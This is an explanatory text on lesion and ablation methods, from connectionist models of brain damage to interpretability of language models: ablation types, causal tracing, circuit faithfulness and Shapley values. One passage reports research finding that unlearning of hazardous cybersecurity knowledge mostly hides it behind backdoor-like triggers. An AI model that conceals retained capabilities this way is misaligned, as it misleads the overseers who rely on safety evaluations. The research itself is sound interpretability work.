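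The network had 60 units for visual knowledge, 20 for functional knowledge, 24 for names and 24 for pictures. Nothing in its design separated living from nonliving things. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, except that names and pictures had no direct link. The network learned random patterns for ten living and ten nonliving things until it could produce each thing's name from its picture and vice versa. Farah and McClelland then destroyed some of the visual or functional units and tested it again. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would score 5%.

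| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

The lesions produced a double dissociation between living and nonliving things. As in Plaut's network for concrete and abstract words, the dissociation reflected a real difference between two parts, but the parts were not divided by category.

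### Why undamaged units fail

After damaging only the visual units, Farah and McClelland also compared the activity of the functional units alone with the correct pattern, on a scale where the intact network scores 1. With 80% of the visual units removed, the functional units scored 0.84 for nonliving things and 0.70 for living things. With 99% removed, they scored 0.81 and 0.65. The network had lost some of its functional knowledge, especially of living things, although every functional unit was intact.

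The reason is that the units in a pattern keep one another active. Suppose that one functional unit stands for giving milk. When the network sees a picture of a cow, this unit gets some of its input from the picture and some from the other units in the pattern for "cow", most of which are visual. We can estimate how much of this support disappears when 80% of the visual units are gone:

living: (0.2 × 16.1 + 2.1) / (16.1 + 2.1) ≈ 29% of the pattern remains

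nonliving: (0.2 × 9.4 + 6.7) / (9.4 + 6.7) ≈ 53% of the pattern remains

This estimate treats all weights as equal and leaves out the input from names and pictures. That input was still intact, which probably helps explain why the functional scores fell much less than the estimate might suggest. Farah and McClelland say that a pattern needs a "critical mass" to become active. Units support one another, which makes the network robust to light damage, but after heavy damage the remaining units cannot reach their proper activity.

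The same pattern appeared in four variants of the network. Two had shorter or longer training, and one lacked a procedure that keeps individual weights small. The fourth had 40 visual and 40 functional units, so the result does not depend on having three times as many visual as functional units.

The simulation removes the main objection to Warrington's explanation, because damage to visual knowledge alone can also impair functional knowledge of living things. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is true, since Farah and McClelland built the separate visual and functional units into the network. Other modellers have also produced a selective loss of knowledge about living things by changing the type of damage instead. The comparison with patients is loose too, because patients answered questions, whereas the network was scored by comparing patterns of activity.

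### Farah's critique and the replies

Another of Farah's examples was the "disengagement" of visual attention. After damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain, people are often slow to notice something on the opposite side if their attention is already on the same side as the damage. Someone who assumes locality might infer that the parietal lobe contains a mechanism for releasing attention. But if the two sides of space compete for attention, damage could cause the same delay without a separate releasing mechanism, by weakening the opposite side's ability to draw attention back.

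Farah thought that researchers could still use lesions to infer how the normal mind works if they replaced locality with the assumption that processing is gradual, spread over many units and interactive.

David Plaut disagreed about what such networks had shown, and the title of his reply states his main claim, *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption* (1994). The disagreement may be partly about what it means for a part to work as before. In Farah and McClelland's damaged network, each functional unit keeps its rule for turning input into activity, so in a weak sense it works as before. But it now receives different input, so its activity changes when the network is shown a cow. Inferring function from a lost ability requires locality in a stronger sense, that the other parts still produce their normal activity during the task.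 The network violates this stronger assumption even if it satisfies the weaker one.

*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) raised a different objection: one can reject the locality assumption without accepting that knowledge is spread over many units. A network with one unit for each familiar person also violates the assumption if those units excite and inhibit one another. The reply added that many neuropsychologists already shared Farah's insight, and that much recent theory avoided the assumption without adopting her approach.

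In *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997), Farah answered that critics had taken her to mean that modularity never holds, when she had claimed only that it does not always hold. She also blamed some of the confusion on the similarity between the words "locality" and "localization". In her network with McClelland, for example, visual knowledge is localized in its own 60 units, but damage to those units has effects elsewhere in the network. Even her modest claim is a serious problem for neuropsychologists, because if locality holds only sometimes, they need a way to tell whether it holds for a given patient.

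### Parts that are necessary but do something else

Some parts supply something that many abilities need. Damage to the brainstem can leave a person in a coma and therefore unable to read, but that doesn't mean reading happens in the brainstem. This kind of mistake is fairly easy to catch by testing other abilities, because they will fail too.

A damaged part may also have supplied input to the part that carries out the ability. McCarthy and Warrington described a patient who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from their spoken names. For nonliving things, the scores were 98% and 89%. They suggested that the brain might have separate stores of knowledge for words and pictures, as well as for living and nonliving things. Farah and McClelland reproduced the main pattern in a network by cutting the connections from names to visual knowledge. The network then failed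 on the name of every living thing, but it still named every picture correctly because its knowledge of living things was intact.

Losing one part can also disturb a distant part, as losing visual units disturbed the functional units. This is harder to discover by testing a patient in different ways, because wrong answers to questions about the uses of animals would have suggested that the functional units themselves were damaged.

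The results for nonliving names in the same experiment show how removing a part might improve performance. The network recognised 66% of these names after losing 80% of the connections from names to visual knowledge, but 80% of the names after losing all of those connections. Farah and McClelland's explanation is that the few surviving connections produced very noisy activity in the visual units, which prevented the functional units from filling in the correct pattern. The difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But damage also improved performance in the speech network that Hoffman and McGlashan pruned to study schizophrenia.

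The surviving connections belonged to a path that the intact network used to recognise every name. They may have become a hindrance only because most of that path was gone, so we should not infer that such connections are useless or harmful in an undamaged network.

### Holding the rest of a language model fixed

Interaction between parts is more limited in a transformer than in Farah and McClelland's network. When a transformer processes a given text, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so an ablation in layer 20 does not change the activity in layers 1 to 19. Locality holds for these layers even in the stronger sense, but it may fail for every layer after the ablation, because they all receive a changed residual stream. Once the model starts generating text, its altered words become part of its input and affect the earlier layers too.

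Researchers can also separate a part's own effect from the disturbance that damaging it causes elsewhere. Millière and Buckner explain a common definition from the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. An ordinary ablation also changes activity in later parts of the network, but after ablating an attention head, a researcher can reset all the later heads and feed-forward layers to their activity in the undamaged run. Any remaining change in the answer comes directly from the head's missing contribution to the residual stream. Without this step, the harm could have come through any later part, and some later parts might have masked it by compensating.

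Researchers can't do this with a patient, so the failure of locality is a much bigger obstacle in studying patients than in studying language models. It still misleads researchers who ablate a part of a model and look only at the final score. A direct effect also doesn't show whether the part provided the answer, strengthened an existing answer, or served some more general purpose.

### Neurons with several jobs

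A damaged part may carry out the lost ability but do other things as well. In Farah and McClelland's network, the patterns for 20 things used the 60 visual units about 255 times in total, so each unit helped represent about four things on average. Someone who removed a unit and tested only one of those things could easily conclude that the unit represented nothing else.

Many researchers have thought that the neurons of large models, the hidden units in their feed-forward layers, are even more mixed. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to store unrelated things, provided those things do not interfere with each other. If this is right, removing a neuron will damage an arbitrary collection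 of abilities, and the neuron's apparent function will depend on which of them the researcher tests.

Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped establish this view but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron extends its job to related cases. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

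Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on how much weak activity he counts and on what he treats as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The summary also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because someone could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

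In November, work from Anthropic partly supported Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

But a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still serve several abilities. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two different contexts, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. If removing this neuron caused errors, someone who tested only questions about computer security might call it a security neuron, and someone who tested only questions about the Bible might call it a religious one, even though it adds the same concept in both contexts. Cammarata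 and Anthropic's results make it more likely that a neuron's function has a short description, but inferring that description from one failed task is still unsafe.

The effect of an ablation also depends on how many neurons contribute to a computation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as "sparse", meaning that few matter at any one time. Keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token raised one model's prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Removing one neuron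 from a large model may therefore reveal little, even if that neuron has a clear function.

### When a few neurons bring down the whole model

Silencing a few neurons can disable a language model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four critical neurons in each of two small Llama-3.2 models and silenced every possible combination of them. Silencing one, two or three did only mild harm, but silencing all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude, meaning the models had almost completely lost the ability to predict text.

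*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found a similar collapse in two models that work with both images and text. As the researchers silenced more neurons, the models' language first got worse and then broke down completely. In tests with pictures of cars, LLaVA broke down at step 5 of this procedure, but InstructBLIP lasted until step 1,200. So although some models have only a tiny number of critical neurons, not all language models do.

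The four neurons have far too few connections to store a Llama model's vocabulary and grammar, so they cannot contain its knowledge of language. More plausibly, as the study of LLaVA and InstructBLIP proposes, silencing the critical neurons causes a numerical shift that destabilises the model's internal representations. Since all later layers take input from the same residual stream, a large enough shift could disable many parts that are themselves undamaged.

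The collapse also does not show that these neurons are specific to language. A language model answers questions about arithmetic or geography in words, so it will fail those too if it can no longer produce a sentence. A useful experiment would be to hold each critical neuron at a constant level instead of silencing it. If the model could then write normally, the neurons were probably supplying a steady background signal that the rest of the model depends on, not information about the particular sentence.

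### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is one way to look for the layer where a model stores a fact. The researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and adds noise to its representation of "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris". The researcher then restores the normal activity of one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to carry the fact, and we might expect it to be the best place to change the fact.

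In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared the results of causal tracing with the success of edits, in which they changed a layer's weights to make the model give a different answer. They found almost no relationship between the two. Knowing which layer they had edited helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but adding the tracing result for that layer improved the prediction very little.

Tracing can fail to predict which edits will work because the two methods test different things. Tracing identifies activity that is enough to restore the usual answer, while an edit succeeds if it produces a new one. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edited layer might add enough evidence for "Rome" to outweigh the evidence for "Paris", even if it had never stored where the Eiffel Tower is. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was in the edited layer, and tracing's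 failure to predict good edits doesn't prove that it found the wrong place.

Shone and Dunlap's results suggest another reason for the mismatch. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and found that models recall facts through several paths. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread across many neurons. Tracing might find one strong path, but an edit also has to overcome the others.

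The same difficulty arises when researchers deliberately remove knowledge from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms resembling a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. Such a model can fail questions about hacking while the parts that store the answers remain intact, much as Farah and McClelland's network failed on the names of animals it could still recognise in pictures.

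## Does it matter how the damage is done?

Modellers have damaged connectionist networks in five main ways. Each alters a different part of the weighted sum that a unit *i* computes, Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaⱼ*, where *aⱼ* is the activation of unit *j*. The right-hand column lists conditions that researchers have imitated with each kind of damage.

| Damage | What changes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | each *wᵢⱼ* becomes 0 with probability *q* | Semantic dementia; damage to white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring |
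| Noise on weights | *wᵢⱼ* becomes *wᵢⱼ* + ε | Herpes encephalitis; damage to grey matter, where most of the cell bodies are |
| Removing units | with probability *q*, all the weights leaving unit *j* become 0 | Stroke; naming problems in Alzheimer's disease |
| Noise on activity | *aⱼ* becomes *aⱼ* + ε | Everyday slips; disorganised action after frontal damage |
| Scaling weights | every *wᵢⱼ* becomes *s* × *wᵢⱼ*, with *s* between 0 and 1 | Faulty regulation by chemicals such as dopamine |

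Here ε is a random number, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. Multiplying every weight by *s* multiplies the whole sum by *s*, so scaling the weights has the same effect as lowering the gain, which Cohen and Servan-Schreiber did in their models of schizophrenia. Scaling is the only one of the five methods that involves no chance.

Researchers disagree about which kind of simulated damage suits which disorder. Bullinaria follows Small's 1991 distinction between diffuse damage, such as scaling all the weights or adding noise to them, and focal damage, such as removing neighbouring units. He considers diffuse damage appropriate for modelling Alzheimer's disease and focal damage for strokes. But Tippett and Farah simulated Alzheimer's disease by removing units.

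For a long time, how a network was damaged hardly seemed to matter. Plaut and Shallice found equivalent reading problems after cutting connections, removing units or adding noise to weights. Bullinaria and Chater compared five kinds of damage in networks that had learned rules with exceptions, and attributed the differences to chance.

Bullinaria explains why the results should be similar in a large network. A lesion that leaves a random fraction α of an output unit's many small contributions has about the same effect as scaling every weight by α:

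total after damage ≈ α × Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaⱼ* = Σ*ⱼ* (α*wᵢⱼ*) *aⱼ*

Noise on the weights pushes the totals up or down at random, but the items that start nearest the threshold still tend to cross it first. This is why different kinds of damage usually destroy items in the same order. The argument doesn't apply to small networks, and Bullinaria's own carefully balanced double dissociation depended on a difference between removing units and removing connections.

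### One model, two diseases

Semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis both tend to damage the front of the temporal lobes on both sides. People with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of all kinds of things, whereas people who have had herpes encephalitis often lose more knowledge of living things than of nonliving things. In 2007 Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that the diseases differ in the type of damage they cause, not its location.

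Researchers compared two kinds of damage in a "hub-and-spoke" network, in which a central hub of hidden units connects to separate groups of units for names, visual features and verbal facts. Cutting connections impaired all categories about equally, as in semantic dementia. Adding noise to the weights impaired animals more, as in encephalitis. They argued that cutting "dims" the network's attractors, while noise distorts them. Distortion should be worse for animals, whose attractors are crowded together because animals share so many features.

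Guest and colleagues tested this claim in 2020 with two sets of training items, neither of which was the exact set from 2007. One came with a public version of the model, and they generated the other from a template that the model's creators had published in 2004. Each set had 48 items in six categories, with 216 possible features, and in both, animals resembled one another more than artefacts (human-made objects) did.

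They trained 20 networks on each set, damaged each network ten times at every level of severity, and tested how well it named items from their visual features. They plotted the share of correct names against the severity of damage and measured the area between the curves for artefacts and animals. In the table, a positive number means the damaged networks named artefacts better than animals overall. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

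| Damage | Items supplied with the model | Items from the 2004 template |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise on weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removing units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The replication with the supplied items succeeded, with cutting connections impairing animals and artefacts about equally and noise impairing animals more. The replication with the older template failed, because cutting connections impaired artefacts more. This reverses the pattern in encephalitis and resembles that of the stroke patients who knew more about animals than about objects.

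The reversal was small and could have been a quirk of one set of items, so Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the same template. Across all 20, cutting connections still favoured animals, by an average of 0.012 (standard deviation 0.006). The reversals after removing units and scaling weights were less reliable, with averages within one standard deviation of zero.

Nobody had thought it important that birds and mammals had about 42 features each in the supplied set but only about 36 in the template set, while artefacts had similar numbers in both. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in the template set more features, the networks behaved like those trained on the supplied set. They concluded that the number of features an animal has and its similarity to other animals have opposite effects on how well a network can still name it after connections are cut. These effects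 must balance for all categories to be lost evenly, as in semantic dementia.

They also found that "dimming" was a poor description of cutting connections, because about half the weights were negative, so cutting removed inhibition as well as excitation. Scaling the weights is closer to dimming, but it didn't affect both kinds of item equally in either set. Lambon Ralph's group had by then proposed a different explanation, in which the two diseases damage different pathways and patients relearn selectively.

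### Making tea and coffee

The other model that Guest and colleagues tested gave nearly the opposite result. In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a recurrent network to make tea and coffee step by step, then added noise to the units that track what the network has already done. A little noise produced slips like those of distracted people, and more noise produced errors like those of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who leave out, add or repeat steps in everyday tasks.

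Guest and colleagues damaged 12 trained copies of the network in all five ways. Four of these, adding noise to activity, adding noise to weights, cutting connections and removing units, produced the same pattern. Errors clustered at the boundaries between subtasks, for instance after adding sugar and before adding cream. Mild damage mostly disrupted whole subtasks, and severe damage disrupted the steps within them. Scaling the weights, however, caused no errors in making coffee until *s* fell below 0.88, or in making tea until *s* fell below 0.49. Below those values, the network's only errors were leaving out subtasks.

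The training tasks still influenced the errors. After mild damage, the network often left out a subtask when making coffee and added one when making tea. It had learned only these two drinks, so slipping from coffee into tea skipped the cream, while slipping from tea into coffee added it. Botvinick and Plaut had compared the network's many omissions with those of patients. Guest and colleagues suspect that a network trained on more tasks would mostly make intrusions instead.

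A damaged network's resemblance to patients may therefore come from its design, its training items, the type of damage or some combination of them. Guest and colleagues observe that modellers usually attribute it to the design, and recommend changing one of these at a time to find out which matters. If several kinds of damage give the same result, as they did in the tea and coffee network, a modeller doesn't need to know which one corresponds to a particular injury, but also can't use the model to tell those injuries apart.

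The type of damage can matter in language models too. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that adding noise matched the naming errors of people with aphasia better than setting units to zero did. The match also depended less on which units were damaged, typically varying by 5.3% of its average with noise and by 23.6% with zeros.

### What to put in place of an ablated part

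Researchers who ablate part of a language model have to choose what the rest of the model receives instead of the part's output. If *a*(*x*) is the part's output on a text *x*, the main options are:

| Ablation | Replacement for *a*(*x*) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of *a*(*x*′) over a set of reference texts *x*′ |
| Resample | *a*(*x*′) for one other text *x*′ |
| Optimal | the constant *a*\* that does the least harm on average |

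*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the method of replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least harm, measured by how far the ablated model's predictions differ from those of the intact model. No formula gives the best constant, so researchers usually start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains the model.

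Suppose a part always outputs 5. The next stage adds an input of 0 or 2, and fires if the total is above 6.

| | Input 0 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, silent | 7, fires |
| Zero ablation | 0, silent | 2, silent |
| Mean ablation | 5, silent | 7, fires |

Zero ablation makes the part look essential, because the next stage never fires without its output. Mean ablation makes it look idle, because the part always outputs 5, so its mean is also 5. Resampling gives the same result for the same reason. Optimal ablation does too, because any constant above 4 and no higher than 6 leaves the behaviour unchanged.

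Both results are correct, but they measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a part's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a particular text. Zero ablation removes both, so it shows what happens when the part is switched off completely. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it tests whether the model uses the differences in the part's output from one text to another. The 5 should matter to an engineer who wants to delete the part to make the model smaller, but not to someone looking for the part that distinguishes an input of 0 from an input of 2.

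The example also suggests that the choice will matter when units' average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of units that were important for grammar. In five models, the harm from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. These models' average activations were close to zero, so the replacement values were nearly the same. In GPT-2, an older model whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

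The methods can also agree because a part's contribution mostly varies with the text. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of maths problems. The model's score on these problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples.

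With mean ablation, the researcher also has to choose the reference texts. One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". If the reference texts are all similar sentences with other names, the average keeps whatever they have in common, including signs that a name should come next. Kevin Wang and colleagues used such texts in a well-known study of this task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead averaged over their models' general training text. This removes more, because it also removes information that is common in the task's sentences but unusual elsewhere.

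### States that never occurred in training

Training adjusts a model's weights only for the combinations of activity that its training texts produce. An ablation can create a combination that no text would produce, and training does not ensure that later layers respond to it sensibly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part's activity.

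Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing part of a model. Deletion is the loss of information that the part supplied. "Spoofing" is the harm from false information that the replacement supplies, which may make the model respond as if it had been given a different text or put it in a state that never occurred in training. A measure of the part's importance should count only deletion.

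The argument for optimal ablation is that zero, mean and resample ablation all remove everything the part's output reveals about the current text, so any difference in harm between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation fixes the part at the constant that does the least harm, so it never does more harm than zero or mean ablation, which also use constants. It never does more harm than resampling either. If *g*(*a*) is the average harm from fixing the part at *a*, resampling produces the average of *g*(*a*) over the values it draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

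Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. If their argument is right, most of the harm researchers measure with the usual methods has little to do with what the component contributes.

However, the constant is optimal only for the texts the researcher used to choose it. If nearly all of them have the same answer, the best constant may supply that answer, making a part that normally works it out look unimportant. Optimal ablation also reduces spoofing without eliminating it, because every possible constant may pass some misleading information to the rest of the model.

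A successful experiment can also involve unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common ways of changing a model's internal activity all moved it further from its natural range than ordinary variation would. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that the shift can also activate a hidden pathway, which produces the expected answer by a mechanism the model never normally uses.

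### How much the scores change

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task with two names, meaning a set of parts and connections that is supposed to carry it out. Researchers test such a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, so one measure is

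faithfulness = 100% × (right name's logit − wrong name's logit, circuit only) / (the same difference, whole model)

Wang's group reported a score of 87% for their circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole parts. Scores were much higher when they ablated individual connections. In the version closest to what Wang's group had proposed, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

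The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the differences before dividing, faithfulness is 2/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, it is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real data, where a few prompts gave scores of tens of thousands of percent.

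The choice of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so they knew its algorithm. One connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit by resampling but checked the results against a list based on zero ablation, which made their search methods look worse than they were.

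The severity of the test matters too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, while replacing some internal values with values from other images. The best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. In a separate comparison, three ways of measuring agreement gave similar results at low swap rates, but at 50% one gave 0.674 and another 0.578, a difference too large to be due to chance.

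Ablation scores still carry information despite these results, because researchers often want to know which parts matter most, and rankings can be more stable than the scores themselves. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small was the most important component for recalling facts, whether it was tested with zero ablation, mean ablation or swapping. A claim that a circuit accounts for 87% of a behaviour is much more sensitive to the method than a claim that one layer matters more than another.

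### Mean ablation or resampling

Researchers who reject zero ablation still disagree about whether to replace activity with its mean or resample it from other inputs. The strictest resampling test is causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It tests a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour by swapping in activity from other texts everywhere the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

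One reason to prefer resampling to mean ablation is that resampling always supplies a value the part really produces, while an average may not. For example, a part might output 0 for a singular subject and 10 for a plural one, with a mean of about 5. If the next stage treats anything above 4 as plural, mean ablation will make it treat every subject as plural.

Resampling can also show more precisely which ability was lost. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and the model continued the pattern correctly 86% of the time. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. With zero ablation, a score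 of 0% could have meant that the model was broken. Here the model could still add, so the heads must have been important for adding the extra one.

The main argument against resampling is that the new value may be natural on its own but conflict with everything else in the model. If the sentence is about "keys" and the replacement comes from a sentence about one key, later layers receive evidence for both singular and plural. Resampling also typically changes a part's output more than replacing it with the mean does. If the output has variance σ², replacing it with the mean typically moves it by σ. The difference between two independent outputs has variance 2σ², so resampling typically moves the output by √2 × σ, about 40% further.

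*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found, as expected, that resampling did significantly more harm than mean ablation in seven of an image-recognition model's 12 blocks and significantly less in none. But the two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

The effect of resampling also depends on the text that supplies the new value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies a model that judges statements true or false. The paper treats each ablation as moving a part's signal some distance towards the opposite verdict. If the original statement is true, a value taken from another true statement may hardly move the signal, while one from a false statement may reverse it.

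Reversing a part's signal can make the part look more important than removing it would. Suppose two parts each contribute −0.5 to a total, and the model answers "yes" only if the total is above 0. Setting one part to zero leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no" and the part looks dispensable. Replacing its output with the +1 it produces on another text makes the total +0.5, so the answer becomes "yes" and the part looks decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effects of zeroing a part and replacing its output are in general unrelated, so neither test can substitute for the other.

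Resampling is the better test of a claim that part of the model makes no difference, because if the claim is true, any value the part naturally takes should work equally well. It is a worse measure of how much a part contributes, because it adds the harm from misleading information to the harm from losing the part. Mean ablation measures contribution better when the average is a plausible value, and optimal ablation does when it isn't. Full causal scrubbing is often impractical because it treats every path through the model separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

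### What to report

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same method. They list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the parts, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
- whether the researcher ablates the parts themselves, the connections between them or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the positions in the text
- whether the ablation removes normal activity or restores it in a disrupted run
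- whether it targets the circuit or everything outside it

Researchers also have to report which measure of behaviour they used and how they averaged it. They should name the test texts and, for mean ablation or resampling, say where the replacement values came from. Asiaee adds that they should report the uncertainty, try both mild and severe interventions, and correct for how many parts they searched to find the most striking one.

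"Head 12 is necessary for choosing the name" leaves out how the head was damaged and how the effect was measured. A more useful report, with invented numbers, would be: "We replaced head 12's output at the last word with its average over 1,000 similar sentences with other names. On 500 new sentences, this reduced the average logit difference from 3.5 to 1.2." Another researcher could repeat that experiment and check whether replacing the output with zero gives a different result.

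## If damage changes nothing, was the part doing nothing?

Karl Lashley never found the place in the cortex where his rats stored their memory of a maze. Small lesions did little harm wherever he made them, and the rats' errors increased with the amount of cortex he removed. He concluded that parts of the cortex could replace one another in this task, which he called equipotentiality, and that performance depended on how much cortex was left, which he called mass action.

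Walter Hunter offered another explanation in 1930. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell or touch. If different areas serve these senses, a small lesion may remove one sense and leave the rat enough of the others to find its way, while a large lesion removes several at once. On this account, the areas have quite different functions, but maze performance is a poor way to distinguish them.

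Neural networks can degrade gracefully for a simpler reason. Every unit contributes a little, and the network has more units than it needs. Take the earlier example of an output that receives a total of 6 from a hundred hidden units and needs only 2.2. If they all contribute equally, it stays on until 64 of them are gone. All the hidden units do the same amount of work, but lesioning any one of them alone would not turn the output off, so none would appear to matter.

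In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished spare copies of a part from degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function or produce the same output. The genetic code is degenerate in this sense, because different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. Unlike identical copies, which can replace each other in every task, degenerate parts overlap in only some tasks, so whether a lesion has an effect depends on the test.

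In the dual-route account of reading, for example, either route can pronounce "tint", so a test made up only of regular words would have missed KT's injury completely and most of WB's. Irregular words like "pint" are needed to reveal the damage to KT's store of words, and non-words like "wint" to reveal the loss of WB's rules.

In 2002, Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea of degeneracy to brain imaging and lesions. If two systems can each support an ability, neither is necessary for it, and lesion studies will find them only in patients who have lost both. Price and Friston recommended scanning patients who can still do a task after losing an area that healthy people use for it, since the scan may show which other system the patients are using.

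### Giving credit to both of two alternatives

The table compares a function that works with either part A or part B alone with one that needs both. A score of 1 means that the function works.

| Parts left | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either of two parts is enough to perform a function, removing only one changes nothing, so measured by single lesions, both parts have an importance of zero. Yet removing both abolishes the function, so at least one of them must have been carrying it out.

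The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group fairly among its members, avoids this. We start with no parts, add them back one at a time in some order, and credit each part with the change in the score when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

value of *i* = average over all orders of [ score(parts before *i*, plus *i*) − score(parts before *i*) ]

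Two parts, A and B, can be added in only two orders. Whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each part therefore has a value of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the two values add up to the score of the intact system. The measure credits both parts because it also counts what each contributes when the other is missing, which a single lesion never tests.

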